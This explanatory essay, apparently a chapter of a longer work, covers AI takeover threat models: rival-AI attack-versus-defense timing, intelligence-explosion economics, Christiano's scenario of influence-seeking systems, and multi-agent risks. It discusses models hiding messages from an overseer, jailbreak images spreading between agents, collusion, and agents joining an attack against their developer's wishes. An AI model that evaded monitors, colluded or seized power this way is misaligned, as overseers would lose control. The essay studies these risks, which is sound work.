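Sable doesn't kill everyone at the first opportunity, because nobody would be left to run the power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares think this restraint would be temporary. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they argue that humans would only slow a superintelligence down, just as a chess program now plays worse with a human partner than alone. But an AI that wanted to do without people would need mines, power stations, chip factories and the means to repair them all, which the chess example doesn't address.

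In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

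Cotra and Lee differ partly over robots. Cotra thinks mainly poor software holds back humanoid robots, while Lee also worries about clumsy hands and constant repairs. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would make about 10 million over ten years. About 5 million would be working at the end if each robot lasted a year, but fewer than 100,000 if each lasted a week.

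Lee also doubts that the AIs would know enough. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that chip shortages give companies a strong reason to train AI on these jobs, and that more capable systems could work out unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

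An AI could take over while still depending on people. Dictators need farmers and electricians, and an AI could rule through people too. Lee accepts that an AI might be able to run a society by telling people what to do through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Our usefulness would therefore protect us from extinction for longer than from losing control. It wouldn't protect us at all from an agent that didn't mind being destroyed along with us.

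Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, far too many for an agent to bribe or threaten in secret. She wants researchers to measure this number and track it as it shrinks. If it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an agent might need only a small group of people who were willing to help or too frightened to refuse.

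## Rivals, lead time and decisive advantage

Another AI could still stop an agent that needed only a few hundred human helpers. A rival of nearly equal ability could find the agent's hidden copies, fix the flaws it planned to exploit, or warn the people it had fooled. A rival that wanted the world for itself would have just as much reason to interfere as one on humanity's side. This is presumably why Sable sabotages Galvanic's competitors.

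An agent can therefore be far ahead of every person and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. Its lead over other AIs also has to last long enough to be useful, which depends on how quickly the agent can attack and how quickly the others can protect themselves.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this into a small model in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect. They imagine two AIs that both seek power, and describe the contest with four lengths of time:

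- Takeoff time (*T*) runs from the moment an AI exists until it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag (*L*) is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (*A*) is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence.
- Defence time (*D*) is how long it needs to plan and set up a defence.

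If the first AI's takeoff starts on day 0, it can attack on day *T* + *A*. The second AI starts on day *L*, finishes its takeoff on day *L* + *T*, and has a defence ready on day *L* + *T* + *D*. The first AI wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

*T* is on both sides, so it cancels:

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready 35 days after the first AI finishes takeoff, which is five days too late, so the first AI wins. If the second AI is 5 days behind, its defence is ready after 25 days and both AIs survive.

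If both AIs take equally long to go through takeoff, a takeoff of one week and a takeoff of ten years would produce the same result, because takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. This undercuts the old association between fast progress and a single agent. But if the second AI copied the first one's methods and finished its takeoff ten days faster, its lag would in effect be ten days shorter.

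Speed can also affect the outcome by changing how long attack and defence take. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the second AI lags by 51, so its defence would be ready on day 101 and the first AI wins by a day. If a shortage of resources made attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days, but the defence would be ready after 126 and the second AI would survive. If both AIs instead worked twice as fast as in the original example, the attack would take 50 days, the defence would be ready after 76, and the first AI would win by 26 days. When attacks take longer than defences, speeding up both without shortening the lag helps the leader.

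### Uncertain times

Nobody knows any of these times, but the model can turn guesses about them into a probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attack time averages 180 days, lag 120 and defence time 90. Let each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of 60 days for attack and 30 for each of the others. The first AI's margin is *L* + *D* − *A*, which averages 120 + 90 − 180 = 30 days. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is

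√(60² + 30² + 30²) ≈ 73 days

A normal variable with these values is above zero about 66% of the time, so there is a 66% chance of a single winner. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the illustration | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Lag averages 60 days instead of 120 | 34% |
| All three standard deviations are half as large | 79% |
| Three rivals, each 120 days behind on average | 47% |

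The third row has the same average times as the first, so two people with the same best guesses can disagree about the outcome only because one is more confident in those guesses. The last row assumes that attacking three rivals takes no longer than attacking one. This favors the leader, because a real agent would probably have to divide its resources.

In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, someone who is confident that the lag will be months, and that attacks and defences will take only days, should put at least 92% on a single winner. The difference between 66% and 92% comes entirely from the inputs, above all whether an attack takes days or months.

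They suspect that attacks will be quick, and quicker than defences. If so, the leader wins however small its lead. Their evidence is from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each find one of a system's 100 flaws at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. The balance can shift as both sides invest more, because a defender who fixes 95 of the flaws will stop most attackers who have found only one.

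This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an attack in the model has to disable the rival permanently. An agent might break into a network in hours, but keeping a well-guarded rival AI from ever running again takes much more work, since it might have backups in several countries and owners who would restart it.

Defenders can also start early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that engineers could find and fix a system's weaknesses before it needs to defend itself. In the first worked case, with a 15-day lag, the second AI would survive if this early work saved it ten days.

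### Which assumptions matter

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions behind the basic model:

1. The first AI can attack but not defend, and the second can defend but not attack.
2. Each does so as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always works against a rival without a finished defence, and never works otherwise.
6. There is only one round.
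7. Neither knows what the other has decided.
8. They can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that letting either AI attack or defend changes little. The leader still has more to gain from attacking, and the second AI still fears that the leader will strike first.

The fifth and sixth assumptions affect the result much more. Together they mean that whether a rival's defence is ready a day early or a day late determines whether it is completely safe or permanently eliminated. If defences improved gradually, a one-day lead would only slightly improve an attacker's chances. An attack might also damage both sides and leave them to fight again. The basic model therefore probably exaggerates the value of a short lead.

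The second assumption matters because an AI might decide not to attack. Suppose an agent values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if its chance of success is above 50%. With the illustrative numbers, it would attack a single rival but leave three alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that an AI would value victory far more than sharing the world, in which case a 47% chance of success would be enough. The decision also depends on how bad failure would be for the AI, so they suggest making failed attacks worse for it, for example by giving AIs something to lose if trade ends.

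An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to hold back, because a more advanced rival might attack it while it prepares its own attack. AI companies keep their best systems secret for a while, so an agent inside one company might know little about its closest competitors.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leading AI couldn't bargain by credibly promising to leave its rival alone, because it would have even more reason to break the promise if its advantage grew. They also doubt that their model fits a conflict between AIs and people, since people have no takeoff time or lag. Even after defeating every other AI, the leader could still have to defeat humanity.

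### How self-improvement could widen a lead

The model measures a lead in days, but an agent's power over its rivals depends on how much more capable it is. Suppose two AIs both double their capability every *d* days, with one *L* days behind the other. At any moment, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

If a rival is 120 days behind, the leader is twice as capable when capability doubles every 120 days, 16 times as capable when it doubles every 30 days, and about a thousand times as capable when it doubles every 12 days. Recursive self-improvement can therefore turn a lead into dominance only if capability doubles in much less time than the lead lasts.

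The ratio between the leader and the rival stays constant while both double at the same steady rate. It grows while doubling gets faster, and it shrinks if the leader's progress slows while the rival is still in its fast phase.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of tasks the best models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. If we take task length as a rough measure of capability, an agent would need a lead of 16 to 28 months to be 16 times as capable as its rival. Doubling would have to become much faster for a lead of a few months to bring an agent close to dominance. Long training runs would make dominance harder to reach. If every improvement needed a new four-month run, an agent with a four-month lead would have time for only one.

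Many people expect doubling to become faster once AI systems do AI research themselves. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that one would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

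If AI progress sped up to three times its recent pace, a four-month lead would amount to a year of progress at the recent pace, and at ten times, to more than three years.

### Whether the improvement would sustain itself

If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine able to design better machines might not cause the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without more staff or hardware. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

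The feedback works like this:

1. Researchers make AI algorithms more efficient, so that the same performance takes less computation.
2. An efficiency gain of 2.7 times raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
3. The better model makes research more productive, which leads to the next efficiency gain.

In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. If that relationship holds, the 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% per point, to keep the next round from being slower than the last.

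Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be lower. But 9% is an average, and the effect of each extra point seems to be growing. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and even the present feedback might be enough.

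In a paper dated 27 October 2026, Tadepalli identifies the same number as the main uncertainty. The usual economic model of research treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of progress. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or it can do its existing tasks with less computation.

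An explosion needs AI both to do more research tasks and to become more efficient at them. If AI could do half of all research tasks, then even with unlimited efficiency on that half, research would be at most about six times as productive as with people alone, because people would still have to do the rest. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. These limits use Tadepalli's estimate of how easily one kind of task can make up for another. If AI learned to do more tasks but became no more efficient, its owners would have to spread the same computers over more work.

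For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates a rate of return that must be above 1 for an explosion to happen. The estimate for capability is 3.45, well above 1, though its 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is just above 1, at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew values from these ranges, an explosion happened 49% of the time. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

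Tadepalli's model leaves out AI companies' need for computing power to train new models and to run experiments. Either need could hold research back, so the 49% isn't an overall probability of an explosion.

Even a real explosion could be too narrow to help with a takeover. Cunningham and colleagues, like Reed, think that rapid gains in optimising algorithms might not carry over to messier work, so an agent with a huge lead in writing efficient code might be no better than its rivals at politics. Some improvements also have a limit. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can at most double its speed.

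### The dispute over computing power

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power. A company that added a million automated researchers but no chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

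Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection in the form economists use before replying to it. Let *K* be computing power and *W* the amount of thinking that goes into research, both set to 1 today. The speed of progress is then

[½*K*^ρ + ½*W*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, and as *W* grows without limit, *W*^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(1/|ρ|). Researchers at Epoch AI took a value of −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing. This gives a ceiling of 2^2.5, so an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress less than six times as fast as today. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's speed.

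Forethought replies that studies of factories are a poor guide. They typically compare workplaces where the ratio of labour to equipment differs by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not the effect of workers becoming smarter and thinking faster.

The better reply is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. For a decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can run fewer experiments close to that size. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is evidence against the objection that efficiency gains don't help because only experiments near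 that size are useful and the gains don't increase their number.

Forethought's argument about the ceiling is less convincing. Forethought considers a limit below ten times today's speed implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Nobody has had unlimited help, so the researchers' answers are guesses. Forethought concludes that bottlenecks probably wouldn't matter until late in an explosion, and gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation within a year.

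Data from AI companies haven't settled whether researchers can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that the two could replace each other in one version of their analysis but depended strongly on each other in another. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger models require larger experiments.

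A ceiling on the speed of AI progress might matter less to the single-agent claim than this dispute suggests. If progress could never exceed six times its present speed, there would be no intelligence explosion. But at that speed, a four-month lead would equal two years of progress at today's rate, which might be enough for a decisive advantage.

### Christiano's objection and the case for sharp jumps

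Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, argues that slightly weaker systems will already have changed the world before any AI can defeat humanity on its own. He expects that by the time one AI can design the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's example, weaker ones will have either greatly advanced human science or killed people in more ordinary ways.

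Christiano gives two reasons. First, AI will improve itself by doing research much as people do, and it will get better at this gradually, so there is no single threshold at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". Second, a system could not easily hide its abilities until it was ready to use them, because companies train AI to do impressive things, and this training selects against systems that perform below their ability. So any system that can build the machines will have had predecessors that visibly did something almost as difficult.

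Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps instead, and argues for them partly by analogy with primates. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, only about three times as large, yet chimpanzees have never come close to building a city. If a modest change in a brain can have such an effect, a modest change in an AI might too, and the company that found it first could suddenly be far ahead. He and Soares draw the same conclusion from a comparison with a nuclear reaction.

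Christiano thinks the primate analogy is badly applied, and more generally that natural selection is a weak guide to how people train AI. A good reason to agree is that AI companies constantly test for useful abilities and spend more on whatever seems to work, whereas natural selection never favored apes for being close to able to build a city. The companies would probably find and sell a half-developed version of an important ability before the full version.

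In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this is a disagreement about the lag, *L*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that unpredictable jumps lengthen it, while more competing projects shorten it. Events since 2022 fit Christiano's picture better so far, because AI systems were writing much of their developers' code and proving theorems before any of them could take over a country. These events don't rule out a later jump.

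Christiano's objection also doesn't show that people would be safe. Weaker AI systems might strengthen a society's defences, or they might fill it with robots and automated factories that a later system could seize. Christiano thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt AI "coup". He also thinks the world could become unrecognisable within a few years, or even months, of people noticing AI's large effects. He doubts only that a lone system would stage a coup in a world that AI had barely changed.

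### What is known about present leads

Public scores give a rough idea of how much time a capability gap represents. Anthropic took at most 19 months to gain the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was already out when Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. At that pace, each point takes about five weeks or less, so a rival one point behind would be about a month behind, and the 120-day lag in the illustration corresponds to a gap of at least three points.

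Followers can also reach an old frontier much more cheaply than the leader did, so a leader has to keep improving its models to stay ahead. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 was among the best language models and cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Less than three years later, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a faster and better model cost about $0.04 per million.

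But public releases may understate private leads. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI had not released the system behind its Navier–Stokes proof. The private lead is the one that matters for a takeover, because an agent could use its abilities inside a company before customers had access to them.

Companies publish some figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

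None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Eight times as much code could contain eight times as many useful ideas or hardly any more, and a hundredfold increase may have started from almost nothing. Forecasts don't narrow the range much either. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, progress might not accelerate much, because each successor could be harder to build than the last.

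Cunningham and colleagues warn that self-sustaining acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in power. A company that pulled ahead could also earn more, buy more chips and train better models, although this would take longer than improving software. At first, such a lead would belong to the company, not to its AI. Christiano expects governments to see any developer with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence and to respond forcefully if they find out in time.

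They could find out sooner if companies published the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask for: the computation used to train each new model, and how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs together.

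## How many agents could cause a catastrophe together

Several AIs could cause a catastrophe together even if none gets far enough ahead to dominate the others. They could cooperate against people. They could all fail at once because they share a flaw. Or they could compete in a way that ruins everyone, as fishing fleets can wipe out the fish they all depend on even though no captain wants that.

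These dangers call for different precautions. Keeping AIs from talking to one another would hamper a conspiracy, but it wouldn't fix a shared flaw, and competitors would find it harder to agree on limits.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. When agents should cooperate but don't, the failure is miscoordination if they share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. By this definition, the fishing fleets are in conflict even without violence. Agents that cooperate when people don't want them to are colluding. A shared flaw can contribute to any of these failures, so the paper lists it as a risk factor rather than a separate kind of failure.

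Researchers tested miscoordination using two versions of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, even though each model correctly followed its own rules. Models without the special training failed in 2.

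Teams of AI agents often fail to coordinate at present. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a study that identified 14 ways such teams fail, using 1,600 annotated records of their work. Similar failures would hamper agents that tried to conspire. But Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AIs get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing aims that clash with ours.

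### Influence-seekers and the shock

Christiano's "bang" combines a shared flaw with something close to a conspiracy. In *What failure looks like*, it develops in this order:

1. Developers try out huge numbers of possible ways for a system to behave, and keep those that score well in training.
2. Some of the resulting systems want influence for its own sake. They score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.
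3. Companies and governments put them to work. The systems make money for their owners and give sensible advice, since being useful is the best way to gain more influence.
4. People try to weed them out. But if people favour systems that seem honest, influence-seekers have a reason to seem honest. Once the systems can outthink human inspectors, people have to automate the inspection, and the inspecting systems may be influence-seekers themselves.
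5. Society comes to depend so much on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together.
6. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few systems misbehave. This enlarges the disturbance and pushes more systems into situations unlike any in their training, so they fail as well.
7. The influence-seekers now have more to gain by securing power for the aftermath than by continuing to obey. When the crisis ends, people cannot get rid of them.

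The spread could take many years, but the loss of control could happen very quickly. The chain of failures in step 6 could happen even if the systems were merely brittle and none of them wanted influence. People might be able to rebuild after that, whereas influence-seekers would make the loss permanent.

AI agents could also cause a catastrophe without planning it together. An influence-seeking AI that rebelled alone on an ordinary day would probably be caught, so each has a reason to behave until it sees others rebel. A large enough shock could lead many of them to rebel at once, much as depositors who have never met all withdraw their money on the same morning in a bank run because each expects the others to.

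Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. If developers improve systems gradually, a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to profit from seeking influence. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default. He also warns that if people handle small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the problem.

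In a quieter version of the scenario, military leaders issue an order one day and the automated forces ignore it. A commenter under the essay thought its wording hid the importance of force. A Vox journalist, for example, had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. The commenter replied that the scenarios involve AI systems controlling armies that even a united humanity could not defeat. Without such armies, people who survived the crisis could start switching machines off.

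### What it takes to collude

Agents that wanted to act together before any shock would need an outcome they all preferred, a way to agree on a plan, confidence that the others would stick to it, and secrecy. Human conspirators often fail on the last two. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them reported it would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 agents, it would be about 0.005%.

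Copies of one model don't choose independently. If one copy would keep a plot secret, nearly all of them might, and then involving more copies would do little to make the plot more likely to be exposed. But the similarity also helps investigators, because a developer who learns that one copy would join a plot also learns something about the others.

Copies of an AI might even cooperate without communicating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Hammond and colleagues describe how a player facing a near-copy of itself might decide to cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Only some decision theorists accept this reasoning, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.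 But if AIs did reason this way, monitoring their messages would not reveal that they were cooperating.

Agents that do need messages might hide them. Motwani and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Hammond and colleagues summarise, told one language model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-2 never succeeded, while Mixtral succeeded 16% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-4 26%. The rates rose when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as copies of one model with access to the same files would. The researchers asked for the hidden messages, so the experiment measures the models' ability to hide them, not their inclination to do so. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

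### Sellers that keep prices high

Economists have studied collusion most closely in markets, where it is very profitable and can be seen in the prices. Two petrol stations on the same road can collude without discussing it. Suppose each earns a profit of 50 a day when both charge a high price. If one charges slightly less, it takes nearly all the customers and earns almost 100 a day, until its rival responds and a price war leaves both with nothing. The station that cut its price gains about 50 for each day before the response and loses 50 for each day of the war. Cutting the price is therefore profitable only if the rival takes longer to respond than the war lasts, so there is almost no point in doing it when the rival uses software that can respond within minutes.

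Something like this seems to have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. According to research by Assad and colleagues (2020), which Hammond and colleagues report, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with any competition. These algorithms were much simpler than language models.

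Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that learning algorithms keep prices high although nobody designed them to collude. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues trace this behavior partly to the agents' worry about starting a price war. They also found that harmless-looking phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose, so a company could overcharge its customers without intending to.

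Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market among themselves. The sellers in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) did this when deciding how much of several goods to produce. The total supply of each good determined its price.

AI sellers that collude on prices cheat their customers, but they do what their owners want, or at least profit from. A takeover would require agents to cooperate against their owners as well. The attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined without their developer's permission, is closer to that kind of cooperation than any pricing experiment is.

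### One flaw in many places

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a large share of the world's agents may run on a handful of them and have the same weaknesses. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when identical agents all make the same mistake, it looks as though they have checked one another's work and agreed. Suppose a company has three AI systems inspect every payment, and each misses 10% of frauds. When all three miss a fraud, the manager sees three approvals. This happens with one fraud in a thousand if the systems' errors are independent, but with one in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot.

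A flaw can also spread from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024), who gave one agent an image designed to override its safeguards. The agent passed the image on in ordinary conversation, and so did every agent that received it. In simulated networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to infect all of them grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled in each round of conversation, 20 rounds would be enough to infect a million. People can stop this kind of spread by cutting the connections between agents, but that doesn't help if every agent had the flaw from the start.

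Errors can build up even when nobody attacks. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer the same factual questions about the text after each round. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. It lost roughly 6% of its remaining accuracy per round, a drop that a test of a single rewrite could easily have missed.

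None of these failures would be a global catastrophe if people could shut the systems down, fix them and carry on. To cause one, a shared flaw has to do permanent damage, for instance by starting a nuclear war, or strike a society that can't manage without the systems while they are being fixed. This is why step 5 of Christiano's scenario matters so much.

### Companies that drift away from people

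Competition could do permanent damage without a plot or a sudden breakdown. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a hypothetical "production web". Software companies start selling AI tools that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use the tools fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt them. The most automated firms work faster and increasingly trade with each other, until mines, builders, utilities and robot factories form a network that no longer needs anything from outside.

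People do well at first because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts see no harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, their factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

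Critch then changes the details of the story. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original, companies abandoned them for digital currencies. The ending stays the same because in every version competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who performs which step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and anyone can lead.

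Correcting or closing one company would therefore achieve little, since another would take its place. Critch thinks people should both make individual AIs care about human survival and reduce the pressure to compete.

In Critch's fastest version of the production web, automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories in the second year. In his even faster "flash war", two hostile countries build systems that detect an attack and automatically retaliate with everything they have, and one malfunction kills everyone. Putting an officer in charge of the decision doesn't help if the officer relies on the same faulty system.

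#### Would the owners let it happen?

A weakness of the production web scenario is that if each company's AI were honest with the owners and did what they wanted, it would warn them that they were about to run out of oxygen. The owners and their governments would then have every reason to stop. A few large states control most of the world's industry, and they have so far avoided nuclear war despite distrusting each other.

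Critch's story partly avoids this problem because the companies in it don't really share their owners' aims. Their training rewarded productive business habits, and nobody knows exactly what goals it left them with. Competition is then only part of the cause of the disaster. It explains why people keep using flawed AIs they might otherwise have switched off. A version in which every AI works as intended would have to explain why people lose the power to object, which is the subject of the gradual disempowerment argument.

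#### Tests of competing agents

In 2011, according to Hammond and colleagues, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million, though nobody wanted that price.

Language models have done poorly in tests that require restraint. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. When one agent took too much, others often did the same. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even though they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options.

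Results also differ between models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a cooperation game over several generations, in which later agents could inherit strategies that had worked. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. A society of AIs could therefore cooperate more or less depending on which model became popular, though newer versions of all three may behave differently.

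### What small simulations leave out

These simulated markets leave out both dangers and safeguards that exist in real ones. An agent that can only set a price can't bribe an inspector or hire a hacker, but its customers also can't sue it and new competitors can't enter the market. Nobody can say in general whether these experiments make agents look more or less harmful than they are.

They are also bad at revealing rare events. If a disaster never occurs in 40 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 7% (at that rate, 40 runs would all go well about one time in twenty). The agents in these experiments also have little at stake. A model that overfishes an imaginary lake may have understood that the lake wasn't real. The German petrol prices are better evidence because real drivers paid them, but they concern a small gain at customers' expense, not an attempt to seize power.

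### Whether many AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. They suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that these AIs could speak up for humanity, and that people could join coalitions with other AIs, much as small countries gain influence through alliances.

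The argument depends on how many allies people would need and on whether the AIs' values are independent. With ten AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

This assumes that each AI turns out well or badly regardless of the others. If all ten came from the same flawed training method, they would all be aligned or all be misaligned, and the chance would be 10%, the same as with one AI.

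| Aligned AIs that people need, out of ten | Chance if independent | Chance if all turn out alike |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If people need at least three of ten independent AIs to be aligned, they are slightly worse off than with a single AI. If one misaligned AI could destroy the world by itself, for example with an engineered virus that nobody could stop, all ten would have to be aligned, and ten AIs would be far more dangerous than one. So the case for many AIs is strong only if defending people is fairly easy compared with attacking them.

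Real AIs would probably fall between the two columns. If there were a 50% chance that all ten shared the outcome of one training method and a 50% chance that their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one ally would be about 38%. Companies train their models on much of the same data, and sometimes on text that other models wrote, so the outcomes may not be independent even if the ten AIs come from different companies.

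#### War and selection

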